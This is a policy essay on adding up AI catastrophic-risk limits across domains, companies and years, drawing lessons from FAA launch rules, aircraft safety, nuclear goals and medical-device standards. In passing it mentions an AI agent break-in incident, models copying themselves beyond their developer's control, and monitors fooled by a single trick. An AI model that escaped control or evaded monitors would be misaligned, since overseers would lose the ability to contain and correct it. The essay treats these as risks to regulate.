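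To see why, imagine 10,000 equally likely versions of next year. Each domain's catastrophe happens in one of them. If the four catastrophes fall in four different versions, then four of the 10,000 contain a disaster. If some fall in the same version, fewer do. No arrangement gives more than four. Mathematicians call this the *union bound*:

P(A or B or C or D) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)

As noted earlier, the bound holds however closely the events are linked. The exact chance does depend on how they are related:

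- **The catastrophes never coincide:** 4 in 10,000.
- **They are independent:** 1 − 0.9999⁴, or 3.9994 in 10,000.
- **They always come together:** 1 in 10,000.

If the catastrophes are independent, the total chance barely changes, because two this rare would almost never strike in the same year. Complete overlap cuts the chance to a quarter but doesn't reduce expected deaths, which are 400 a year in all three cases if each catastrophe kills a million people. With complete overlap, the country faces a one-in-10,000 chance of losing four million people instead of a four-in-10,000 chance of losing one million. A regulator who is especially averse to large disasters would consider that worse.

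### Six developers and ten years

Current rules mostly apply to each developer separately, and they stay in force year after year. If six developers each barely meet the four limits for ten years, the total risk combines 6 × 4 × 10 = 240 chances of catastrophe.

| Who and how long (invented limits) | Upper bound | If all are independent | If domains and developers overlap completely |
|---|---|---|---|
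| One developer, one year | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Six developers, one year | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| Six developers, ten years | 2.4% | 2.37% | 0.1% |

The last column still treats the years as independent. On that assumption, a set of limits that each allow a one in 10,000 chance can together permit a chance of about one in 42 over a decade.

The true figure is between 0.1 and 2.4 percent, depending largely on how far one company's model can substitute for another's. If only one terrorist group is capable of a certain attack, having six suitable models instead of one doesn't increase the number of capable groups. But a group that one company turns away can try the other five. Loss-of-control risks probably overlap less between companies, because each company's systems could fail in their own way.

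A regulator can also work backward from a total. To keep the decade's risk below 1 percent, it would divide 1 percent by 240 and set each limit at one in 24,000 a year. If a seventh company entered the market, the regulator would have to tighten every limit to one in 28,000 or accept a higher total.

These calculations need a probability for each domain, but a trigger that applies when a model can "significantly help" a novice doesn't include one. Someone has to estimate the risk at that trigger before the total can be calculated, and such estimates are often weak.

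### How the safer model can be the one that fails

Separate limits can also rank models in the wrong order. Here are two invented models, with risks per 10,000 years and a limit of 1 in each domain.

| Domain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Cyberattack | 0.9 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0.9 | 0 |
| Manipulation | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3.6** | **1.1** |
| **Limits exceeded** | None | One |

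Model B triggers extra safeguards and Model A does not, although B's total risk is less than a third of A's. With four domains, a model that stays under every limit can have almost four times the total risk of a model that exceeds one. With ten domains, it can have almost ten times the risk.

The mistake also affects where developers spend money. Model B's developer has to remove a risk of 0.1 in 10,000, whatever that costs, while Model A's developer doesn't have to do anything, even if a cheap safeguard would remove 20 times as much risk.

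Nobody can measure AI risk well enough to tell 0.9 from 1.1. Defenders of separate limits could raise this in reply, but the uncertainty makes Model A look worse. Suppose that for each of A's four estimates, there is a 30 percent chance that the true risk is above the limit. If the errors are independent, the chance that A exceeds at least one limit is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. Being just under every limit is therefore a reason for concern, and a rule that checks one domain at a time doesn't account for it.

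A combined limit of 2 in 10,000 would block Model A and allow Model B. It would also allow a model with a risk of 1.9 in 10,000 from CBRN weapons alone, which officials might not want if they had good reason to be stricter about those weapons.

### Splitting and merging domains

The allowed total also depends on how the regulator divides risks into domains. The EU Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one domain. If a regulator gave each its own limit of one in 10,000, the example would have seven limits instead of four, and the allowed total would rise from 4 to 7 in 10,000. A model with a chemical risk of 0.8 in 10,000 and a biological risk of 0.8 in 10,000 would fail before the split and pass after it. Merging all four original domains under a single limit of one in 10,000 would cut the allowed total from 4 to 1 in 10,000.

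Experts divide the dangers differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, while the EU Code has one category for loss of control. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of severity for loss of control. A company that gave each degree its own limit of one in 10,000 could allow three times as much total risk of losing control as it would under a single limit of one in 10,000.

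Regulators often have good reasons to split a domain, since chemical and biological weapons need different tests and specialists. They can keep the total constant by dividing the old limit among the new domains, which in this example gives each of the four CBRN risks a limit of one in 40,000, or 0.25 in 10,000. But dividing the limit makes the ranking problem worse. A model with a biological risk of 0.3 in 10,000 and no other CBRN risk would now fail, although the undivided limit would have allowed more than three times that risk.

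### How launch regulators came to add up their limits

For space launches, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first limited only the risk from falling debris, using a US Air Force figure of 30 expected casualties per million launches. In 2000 it proposed applying the same figure to debris, toxic release and distant blast combined. Commenters objected that this was too strict. In 2006 the FAA instead gave each of the three hazards its own limit of 30 in a million, which allowed a total of 90 in a million, three times what it had proposed.

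The FAA later explained in the Federal Register (2014) that a rocket could launch with a risk of 30 in a million from each hazard, but not with 31 in a million from debris alone. The agency had known from the start that a total would be better. It had called assessing all hazards together "an ideal approach", but gave three reasons for not doing so.

One problem was that toxic gas, debris and blast injure people in different ways, which made the injuries hard to add together. The FAA solved this with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which rates injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (not survivable). The calculations for all three hazards count only injuries at level 3 ("serious") or above, so a person poisoned by gas and a person cut by glass each count as one casualty if their injuries reach that level.

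Analysts had also made cautious assumptions that contradicted each other. The cautious assumption for a blast is that everyone is indoors, near windows that could shatter, while for toxic gas it is that some people are outdoors. Adding the two worst cases would count the same people as both indoors and outdoors. The FAA responded by using realistic assumptions about where people are and applying them to every hazard.

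The last reason was a lack of historical data to justify a combined limit above 30 in a million. By 2010 the Air Force had conducted more than 5,000 launches, and both it and NASA had adopted a combined limit of 100 in a million. The FAA cited this experience when it proposed the same limit, written as one in 10,000. The FAA also had a practical motive, because every commercial mission to the International Space Station had needed a waiver from the old limits.

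The launch record is limited evidence that the risk estimates were accurate, because a record without casualties was likely either way. Even if all 5,000 launches had carried the full risk of 90 in a million, the expected number of casualties would have been only 0.45. During the rulemaking, the engineering firm ACTA similarly objected to relying on a few successful missions with waivers. The FAA replied that it was relying on the judgment of the Air Force and NASA, which had examined the available data, rather than on those missions.

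The combined limit fixed the ranking problem without making the rule stricter. Any launch that met the three old limits had a total risk of at most 90 in a million, so it also meets the new limit. A combined limit for AI could likewise be no stricter than the separate ones. In the four-domain example, a limit of 4 in 10,000 on the total would allow every model that the separate limits allow.

The launch limit applies to the expected number of casualties per launch, not the probability of an accident. The expected casualties from each hazard add up to the exact total, even if the hazards are related, whereas adding the accident probabilities gives only an upper bound on the chance of any accident.

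The FAA added the risks from different launch hazards even though the estimates were imprecise, and rounded the total to one significant figure. For example, the Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, and two valid methods put its chance of failing on its next flight at under 2 percent and over 4 percent. Adding risks this way works when estimates are off by a factor of two, but it would work much less well for loss of control of AI, where estimates can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

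The FAA also deliberately split one limit in two. It had originally applied a single limit of 30 in a million to the launch and reentry of a reusable vehicle together. It refused to set separate limits because the total could then reach 60. In 2010 SpaceX planned a mission with a total risk of 47 in a million. The FAA granted a waiver because launch and reentry were each below 30, and because the company would check the spacecraft's condition in orbit before deciding whether to bring it down. The 2016 rule made the separation permanent and gave each phase its own limit of one in 10,000, or 100 in a million. The check in orbit is a good reason to decide on launch and reentry separately, but the total risk permitted for a mission still rose from 30 to 200 in a million.

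In August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* still applied the combined limit to each launch, without limiting the number of launches. A limit of one in 10,000 expected casualties per launch would allow 0.01 expected casualties a year from 100 launches and 0.1 from 1,000. A rolling limit, which caps the total risk within a moving period, can control this growth. *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026) reports that the FAA had a rolling limit for the risk that launches pose to aircraft, but eliminated it as launches became more frequent. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency plans a broader overhaul of launch licensing in 2027, so more changes may follow.

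### How aircraft regulators divide a total

Aircraft regulators worked in the other direction. As described earlier, British officials divided a combined limit of one in 10 million per flight-hour equally among an assumed 100 catastrophic system failures:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

This avoids the splitting problem as long as the count is right. If an aircraft had 250 possible catastrophic failures and each just met its limit, the total would be 2.5 in 10 million. Under its guidance, the FAA can also accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit. If all 100 failures passed at three times the limit, the total would be 3 in 10 million.

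Aviation risk is measured as an average probability per flight hour, so the yearly risk depends on how much people fly. Suppose an airline has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. At a risk of one in 10 million per hour, it should expect 0.3 catastrophic system failures a year, or about one every three years. A similar unit for AI might be risk per model-year or per million hours of use, and regulators would still need to know the number of model-years or hours to calculate the total risk.

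Officials could make this division because they had an accident record to start from, a shared definition of a catastrophe, and engineers who could list an aircraft's functions and study how each might fail. The FAA has kept the Concorde-era figures because the safety of aircraft in service has remained acceptable. An AI regulator could copy the arithmetic, but it would have no comparable record to show whether its assumed number of dangers was reasonable.

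The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Its one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies only to combinations of failures.

### When the sum comes out too low

The union bound always holds, but people can apply it to the wrong numbers, most simply by leaving out a domain. Chin notes that the leading AI companies typically assess CBRN weapons, cyberattack and sudden loss of control, and adds three more risks: gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. If the three assessed risks were each 1 in 10,000 and the other three were each 5 in 10,000, the companies' sum would be 3 in 10,000, while the sum for all six would be 18 in 10,000.

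A less obvious mistake is to assess each domain as though nothing else had changed. Suppose biologists estimate a model's biological risk at 0.5 in 10,000, assuming that DNA suppliers catch 80 percent of suspicious orders. If the same model can fool the suppliers' screening software every time, five times as many of those orders get through, and the risk rises to 2.5 in 10,000. As in the earlier example of a tricked DNA supplier, neither domain's trigger would fire, and the sum of the estimates would be too low.

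The FAA observed that conditions that increase the risk from one launch hazard usually make another less significant. One SpaceX launch in 2012 had an estimated debris risk of 98 to 121 in a million, a toxic risk below 10 in a million and almost no blast risk, so errors in combining them hardly mattered. AI risks often rise together, since a model that is better at planning and deception is probably more dangerous in several domains at once.

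Two events that each fall short of a catastrophe can also cause one together. Suppose a catastrophe means at least a million deaths. An AI-assisted outbreak that would kill 800,000 people doesn't qualify, and neither does a cyberattack that shuts down hospital computers for a month. But if the cyberattack happens during the outbreak, 1.2 million people die. Assessors who each consider only their own domain could correctly report no catastrophic risk and miss this combination.

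If the outbreak has a yearly chance of one in 1,000, the hospital attack has a yearly chance of one in 100, and the two are independent, the chance of both in the same year is one in 100,000. If whoever releases the pathogen always attacks the hospitals too, the chance of both is one in 1,000, which is ten times the limit for a whole domain.

Aircraft engineers have to look for dangerous combinations of failures. The FAA warns that failures that are minor individually may be catastrophic together. It accepts separate assessments of each system where the connections between systems are simple and well understood. For complex or closely connected systems, it recommends starting from the whole aircraft and working down. An AI model that uses the same abilities for biology, hacking and persuasion seems much closer to a complex or closely connected system.

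Some events belong to two domains. The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was both a cyberattack and a failure of control. If the assessors in both domains count such an event, the sum of the domains' risks is somewhat too high but still a valid upper bound, whereas if each group leaves it to the other, the sum is too low. A regulator that wants a valid upper bound should tell each group to count every event that involves its domain, even if another group also counts it.

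### Causes that several domains share

A trained model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers that training has set. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can try to remove the safeguards against every kind of misuse at once. Suppose the yearly chance of a theft is one in 100. While the safeguards hold, the risk in each of four domains is 0.5 in 10,000. After a theft, it rises to 100 in 10,000. The risk in each domain is then:

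0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 1.5 in 10,000

That is above the limit of 1. The union bound still works and gives a total of about 6 in 10,000. But if each domain's specialists assume that preventing theft is someone else's job, they will each report 0.5 and the total will appear to be 2 in 10,000.

Separate assessments can also make a shared safeguard look less valuable than it is. In this example, preventing theft would lower the risk in each domain by about 1 in 10,000, but the total risk by about 4 in 10,000. A biosecurity team deciding whether to pay for better security for the model weights would see only a quarter of the benefit.

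If a manufacturer can't show the FAA that several failures are independent, the agency treats them as one. Manufacturers therefore look for a fire, a loss of power or a faulty sensor that could disable several systems together, and they check all the equipment installed in the same part of the aircraft. AI developers could similarly examine a monitoring program that watches for both biological and cyber misuse. If one trick gets past the monitor in both domains, the developer shouldn't count the monitor as two independent safeguards.

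### Harm that builds up gradually

The dangers discussed so far are events that either happen in a given year or don't, but some harms don't occur at a single moment. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy defined a catastrophe as devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objects that several models could each be below the threshold for catastrophic risk and still exceed it together. Criminals might combine models that testers had found safe individually, or automation across many industries might gradually make a society fragile.

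Suppose a country's water companies let AI systems run their plants, and each year 10 percent of the remaining staff who can operate a plant by hand leave without being replaced. No single year's loss is dangerous. After seven years, fewer than half of those staff are left, and a software failure that the original staff could have handled may cut off water to millions of people. An assessor who looked only at the risk each new model added would find almost none to report.

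Adding up the risk figures for each domain leaves out harm that isn't included in any of them. Such harm may also come about indirectly. Kasirzadeh gives the example of advanced AI setting off an arms race that makes war more likely, and Chin gives the example of mass unemployment leading to political breakdown. In both cases, a regulator would struggle to say how much of its limit each model had used up.

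Kasirzadeh suggests simulating interactions among many models, but warns that the results might not carry over to the real world and shouldn't be the only safeguard. An aggregate risk number would leave out the same harms unless someone deliberately included them. For some of these harms, measuring the underlying weakness directly may be more practical, for example by counting the water companies that could still run their plants by hand for a week.

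## Can separate triggers be combined with an overall judgement?

A regulator can use separate triggers for everyday decisions and still limit the total risk. It can decide how much total risk is acceptable, then set each trigger to stay within that limit. It can also require a company to judge all the risks together after each has passed its own test. Nuclear regulators in the United States chose a public goal for total risk, with simpler measurements to support it.

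### Working backward from a risk limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al.) recommends that a company or regulator set a risk threshold, use a risk model to find the capability at which an AI model would exceed that threshold, and then make most decisions by testing for that capability. People can then argue about the risk estimate when they design the trigger instead of at every release.

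This example uses invented numbers to take one trigger through these steps. A government will accept a 0.2 percent yearly chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off power to millions of people. Analysts expect 20 groups a year to attempt such an attack, so each attempt may have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of success. Experts then estimate how that chance depends on the AI model's score on a hacking test.

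| Test score | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Yearly risk without safeguards | Share of the risk that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 50,000 | 0.04% | None |
| 40% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | None |
| 60% | 1 in 2,000 | 1% | 80% |
| 80% | 1 in 400 | 5% | 96% |

The trigger should be set at 40 percent. If a model scores 60 percent, its developer has to show that the safeguards remove four-fifths of the risk, for example by keeping 16 of the 20 groups from using it. An inspector can check the score and the safeguards without having to re-estimate the chance of a blackout.

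The derivation also shows when the trigger needs to change. If intelligence agencies later count 40 groups instead of 20, each attempt can have at most a one-in-20,000 chance of success, and the trigger has to drop below 40 percent. A trigger that applies when a model "significantly" helps attackers gives no such guidance. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out six steps for building risk models, adds that predictions using words like "significantly" are hard to prove wrong, so analysts learn little from them.

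Because risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would also consider expert judgment and engineering principles such as having backups. A company might keep a trigger that is too lax according to its own risk estimate if the capability is very beneficial or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. This flexibility is reasonable when the estimates are poor, but it means the total risk no longer has a known upper limit.

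They also suggest using the risk estimate as an alarm. If it exceeds the threshold, the company would have to run further tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or the regulator, who might be able to veto the release. A rough estimate of total risk could be used the same way, since it might be good enough for deciding whether someone senior should look again even if it is far too uncertain for deciding whether a company may release a model.

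### Dividing a risk budget

The three steps can be carried out for one domain at a time, so they limit total risk only if someone adds up the thresholds. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start from the total instead. Most of them work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They define *risk tolerance* as the aggregate risk from AI that society is willing to accept, and they treat it as a total that a developer can divide among different capabilities.

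Suppose a developer is allowed to add at most a 0.5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe. It assigns 0.2 percentage points to cyberattack, 0.1 to biological weapons and 0.1 to loss of control, and reserves 0.1 for dangers nobody has listed. The cyber share becomes the 0.2 percent limit in the table above. If the estimates are sound and the reserve is large enough, staying below every trigger keeps the total below 0.5 percent.

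A budget also shows when a developer is stricter about some risks than others. Anyone can see that this developer allows twice as much risk from cyberattack as from biological weapons, and ask why. Campos and colleagues would let expected benefits and the company's priorities guide the division, so a company that specializes in coding might allocate more of its budget to cyber risk. That reason might not satisfy a hospital whose computers go down. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the overall tolerance through a democratic process, and a similar argument supports letting regulators limit how unevenly companies may divide it.

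Each trigger in their framework pairs a *key risk indicator*, such as a test score, with a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work. The tolerance and either indicator together determine the other indicator. If the best available safeguards remove 90 percent of the risk, the developer in the table must stop before the risk without safeguards exceeds 2 percent, at a score somewhere between 60 and 80. Campos and colleagues think the worst dangers usually involve this situation. Few safeguards exist, so a developer can mainly vary how capable its models are.

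They also want developers to watch for changes outside the company, such as criminals using AI more often. Triggers would then reflect risk more accurately, since the same model becomes more dangerous when more people try to misuse it.

Their fictional example, published in February 2025, shows how quickly the numbers can go out of date. In it, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues were excluding Cybench from their own method because leading models scored about 93 percent on it. A company with such a trigger would need a new test, but it would still know what level of risk that test had to represent.

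Anterola and colleagues also used their estimate of the harm from public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview to work backward from a limit of $1 billion in added cybercrime a year. To stay below that limit, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them. An auditor could compare that target with how often banned users get past identity checks or evade monitoring. The 1.5 percent figure depends on the same guesses as the harm estimate, and Anterola and colleagues don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve it.

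Some harms are hard to measure in a common unit, but a risk budget can still partly work. Campos and colleagues would accept a limit such as a 10 percent yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, without a figure for the damage. Regulators can still add the probabilities of different scenarios. If the limits for three scenarios are 3, 2 and 1 percent, the chance that at least one happens is at most 6 percent, even if nobody can say how many dollars of damage equal one death.

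Like any single pass mark, a budget still gives a developer just under the limit no reason to do more. Many industries therefore use two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and between the two, the operator must keep reducing risk until the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Engineers call this keeping risk *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. Model A in the previous section stayed just under all four limits, but under ALARP its developer would have had to adopt the cheap safeguard it could otherwise ignore. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the principle vague and think it can lead to harmful caution.

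### Common tiers for every company

If six companies each have a yearly risk budget of 0.5 percent, the public may face a yearly risk of up to 3 percent. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. The memo reports on a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It points out that most discussion concerns how each company manages its own risks, while society accepts their combined risk.

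They propose standard tiers based on expected harm, perhaps named "acceptable," "risky," "dangerous" and "unacceptable." Shared tiers would let officials roughly add up the risk from different companies. Suppose "risky" means a yearly chance of catastrophe of up to one in 10,000 and "dangerous" means up to one in 1,000. If four companies each have one risky model and two each have one dangerous model, the total is at most 24 in 10,000. Officials can't do this today because one company's second tier may represent a very different amount of risk from another's.

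Caputo and colleagues would use numbers only where the evidence allows. They consider cyberattack the most promising domain for this, because small attacks will probably come before large ones and existing reporting systems will record many of them. Elsewhere, they would define tiers by scenarios, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions below. For loss of control, the top tier might be a model that runs indefinitely on computers its developer can't reach, and a lower tier might be a model that copies itself outside the developer's computers but is soon shut down. Where scenarios don't work either, they fall back on capability thresholds.

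This compromise keeps domains with poor evidence inside the system, but regulators cannot add a scenario to a probability. A total from such tiers would therefore cover cyberattack reasonably well but omit most of the risk from loss of control, which may be the largest part of the overall risk.

The tiers would include safety buffers that depend on how uncertain the measurements are. Suppose the dangerous tier starts at a risk of one in 10,000. If estimates of cyberattack risk could be three times too low, the cutoff for those estimates drops to one in 30,000. If estimates of loss-of-control risk could be 100 times too low, their cutoff drops to one in a million. This gives companies a reason to improve their evidence, since less uncertain estimates would need smaller buffers. The buffers could also put nearly every advanced model in the dangerous tier, which companies would resist.

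Regulators could let companies choose their own safeguards as long as the remaining risk was low enough, or they could require certain safeguards whatever the cost. Caputo and colleagues see the first option as more flexible and the second as better where regulators don't trust companies to weigh cost against risk. Their example of a safeguard regulators might require outright is protection against theft of model weights. No single domain's team sees the full benefit of preventing such a theft.

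### Judging each hazard and then the whole

All of these methods need at least some probabilities, but European law also has a form of overall judgment that doesn't. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, "as well as the overall residual risk," be judged acceptable. *Residual risk* is what remains after the developer has added its safeguards. Article 9 covers *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. General-purpose models have separate rules.

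Makers of medical devices have had the same two-part duty for years under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of their products. For a pump that delivers drugs into a patient's vein, the manufacturer lists hazards such as overdose, air bubbles and electric shock, reduces the risk from each one, and checks what remains against criteria it wrote in advance. Then it has to weigh the remaining risks together against the benefits of using the pump.

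The standard doesn't require the manufacturer to add up probabilities. It leaves the choice of method open, and manufacturers typically combine several:

- They look for safeguards that conflict. One warning may tell nurses never to leave an unconscious patient, while another tells them to stand well back during an X-ray.
- They look for hazards that have a common cause or make each other worse. Five alarms may each be sensible, but together they may teach staff to ignore alarms.
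- They compare the device with similar ones already in use, including their record of accidents.
- They ask clinicians who know how people really use such devices whether the whole is acceptable.

In its risk management plan, the manufacturer must document its method and criteria for judging overall risk, which may differ from the criteria for single hazards. If the overall risk is too high, the manufacturer can add safeguards, change the device or narrow its intended use. If the overall risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must still tell users about significant remaining risks. After the device is sold, it must collect information that might show the judgment was wrong.

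This procedure catches some of the problems that separate triggers miss, especially interactions between hazards. It doesn't produce a bounded total, because "acceptable" isn't defined by a number. It also relies on a pump having one intended use, a known group of patients and older pumps to compare it with, and frontier AI mostly lacks equivalents. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, and its benefits are hard to weigh against its dangers. Caputo and colleagues give the example of comparing economic growth with the expected deaths from a terrorist attack, and recommend concentrating on harm until there are better ways to measure benefits.

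Comparison with similar products can also mislead. A drug pump that is as safe as pumps with a good 20-year record is probably safe, but being as safe as last month's AI models is much weaker evidence that a new model is safe, because those models have hardly any record.

### What AI companies have written about overall risk

The EU Code's requirement about overall systemic risk applies the same two-part duty to frontier AI. The company must make its argument for a particular model in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the company must justify in detail why it accepts the risks, describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to go ahead.

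Outsiders may see little of this. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary company, commits that company to publishing summaries of its framework and Model Reports. The template's summary repeats, almost word for word, the Code's requirement to analyze whether each risk "and overall systemic risk" are acceptable. It then describes tiers, tests and safeguards for each risk but no separate step for combining the risks. METR warns that the draft may not fully comply with the Code and doesn't represent METR's recommendations. Still, a company that copied the summary would acknowledge its duty to assess overall risk without explaining how it does so.

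The companies' public descriptions also focus on separate categories. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law and other regulations. The announcement of the framework lists cyberattack, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control, and describes a system of tiers for evaluating models against these categories. It doesn't mention judging all the categories together.

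Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further safeguards. In an earlier update, Google DeepMind (2025) said it conducts "holistic assessments" that include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". That could mean a judgment across all domains or only a thorough judgment of each, so a regulator would need to ask which the company means.

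Companies also differ in where they put such commitments. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, Anthropic and OpenAI have published compliance frameworks separate from their voluntary policies, while Google has not. A company that makes its broadest safety argument under a voluntary policy can revise that policy more freely than a document it must legally follow.

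### A public goal with measurable substitutes

American nuclear regulators kept an overall safety goal without calculating the overall risk for every decision. After the dispute over the *Reactor Safety Study* and the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent years debating how safe reactors should be. In its 1986 policy statement, the commission said that people living near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. It also said that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

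The Commission set numbers for these goals by comparing the risks from reactors with ordinary risks. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The same 0.1 percent limit applies to deaths from cancer. Americans then had a yearly risk of accidental death of about five in 10,000, so the limit for reactor accidents was about five in 10 million a year.

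Both goals depend on who counts as living nearby. A 1983 version counted cancer deaths within 50 miles of a plant, and the 1986 version counted them within 10 miles. The smaller area makes the goal stricter, because including more distant residents lowers the average risk.

Calculating deaths requires a model of the reactor, the building around it, the weather and the evacuation. So regulators mostly use two earlier events in an accident. Serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material before people can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000 years. Suppose such a release would give an average nearby resident a 3 percent chance of dying soon afterward. Multiplying that chance by the release limit of one in 100,000 per year gives a yearly risk of three in 10 million, which is within the goal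 of five in 10 million.

This calculation checks the substitute against the health goals. The 1986 statement also suggested a limit of one in a million per year on the chance of a large release. The Commission's staff later found that this limit was much stricter than the health goals required, and stopped working on it. Without the health goals, they would have had nothing to check the limit against.

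The Commission also looks at a plant's total risk when the plant proposes a change that would add risk. Under guidance first issued in 1998, it will normally consider an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year even if the plant has not calculated its total. It will consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 only if the plant can show that its total is below one in 10,000. AI companies that measure only marginal risk have no equivalent check on the total, so a long series of small increases can pass.

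The goals cover only the risk at each plant, so 100 reactors that just met the core damage limit would together have about one such accident per century. A plant also doesn't have to meet the goals to keep its license. As Koessler and colleagues describe, the Commission uses them mainly to judge whether the whole industry needs new requirements. An uncertain estimate can be good enough for that modest role.

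An AI regulator could look for similar events partway to disaster, such as the theft of a leading model's weights, a model running outside its developer's control, or an agent breaking into a real company undetected. Such events contribute to risk in several domains at once, and regulators could count them when they occur. The July 2026 case of OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in is one example. But AI lacks the other half of the nuclear method, a tested model that links these events to deaths. Without it, a regulator could set a limit on weight thefts and still not know how much total risk it had allowed.

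### Outside review of a written argument

A company can also argue in writing that its models are safe enough and let outsiders check the argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for Risk Reports and has sections on their contents, publication and redactions, and on selecting external reviewers and giving them access.

Suppose a company reports a low risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, meaning that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and an outside reviewer agrees.

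The reason the risk is low matters more here than the shared conclusion that it is low, and a regulator who read only the word "low" would have missed that reason. Good safeguards may keep the risk low even as models improve. But if the risk is low because the models' capabilities are weak, the argument becomes less reliable with each new model, and Anthropic would need a different one before its models became capable enough to raise the risk.

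In the review, access to unpublished material also let METR reach a conclusion that ordinary readers couldn't have reached. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Even a sound argument about misalignment would leave out the risk that criminals misuse the same model. To meet the Code's requirement, the company would still have to argue that all the risks together are acceptable.

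### Whether an overall judgment adds discipline

Critics can object that an undefined overall judgement gives companies more discretion without improving safety, because a company under pressure to release a model will usually find the overall risk acceptable.

Company governance gives this objection some force, because where oversight is weak, a few executives could make the overall judgement without an independent check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the median company scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk management, and that seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. It was often unclear who could make or veto the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reported that the leading companies had since published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds,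 truly independent audits and clear decision authority.

The Code's wording limits the damage, though. A company may go ahead only if each risk is acceptable and the overall risk is too, so it can't use a favorable overall judgment to justify releasing a model that fails in one domain. On paper, the overall judgment can only block a release that the separate criteria would have allowed. If a company treats it as a formality, the separate criteria still apply. The remaining danger is that officials or customers mistake the formality for a real assessment and are falsely reassured.

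The medical and nuclear examples suggest how to make the judgment more than a formality. A company could name the person who makes it and write down the method before seeing the test results. Regulators could require the company to list the interactions it considered, such as a cyberattack during an outbreak, and explain why it dismissed each one. An outside reviewer could see evidence withheld from the public.

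The Code's most useful existing requirement may be that companies describe when their justification would fail. Suppose a company argues that its model's overall risk is acceptable because the model can't complete a long attack without human help, and because fewer than one in 1,000 banned users regain access. Either claim could prove false. If testers later watch the model complete such an attack, the AI Office can reopen the decision without its own estimate of total risk, because the company has already said that its argument depends on this not happening.
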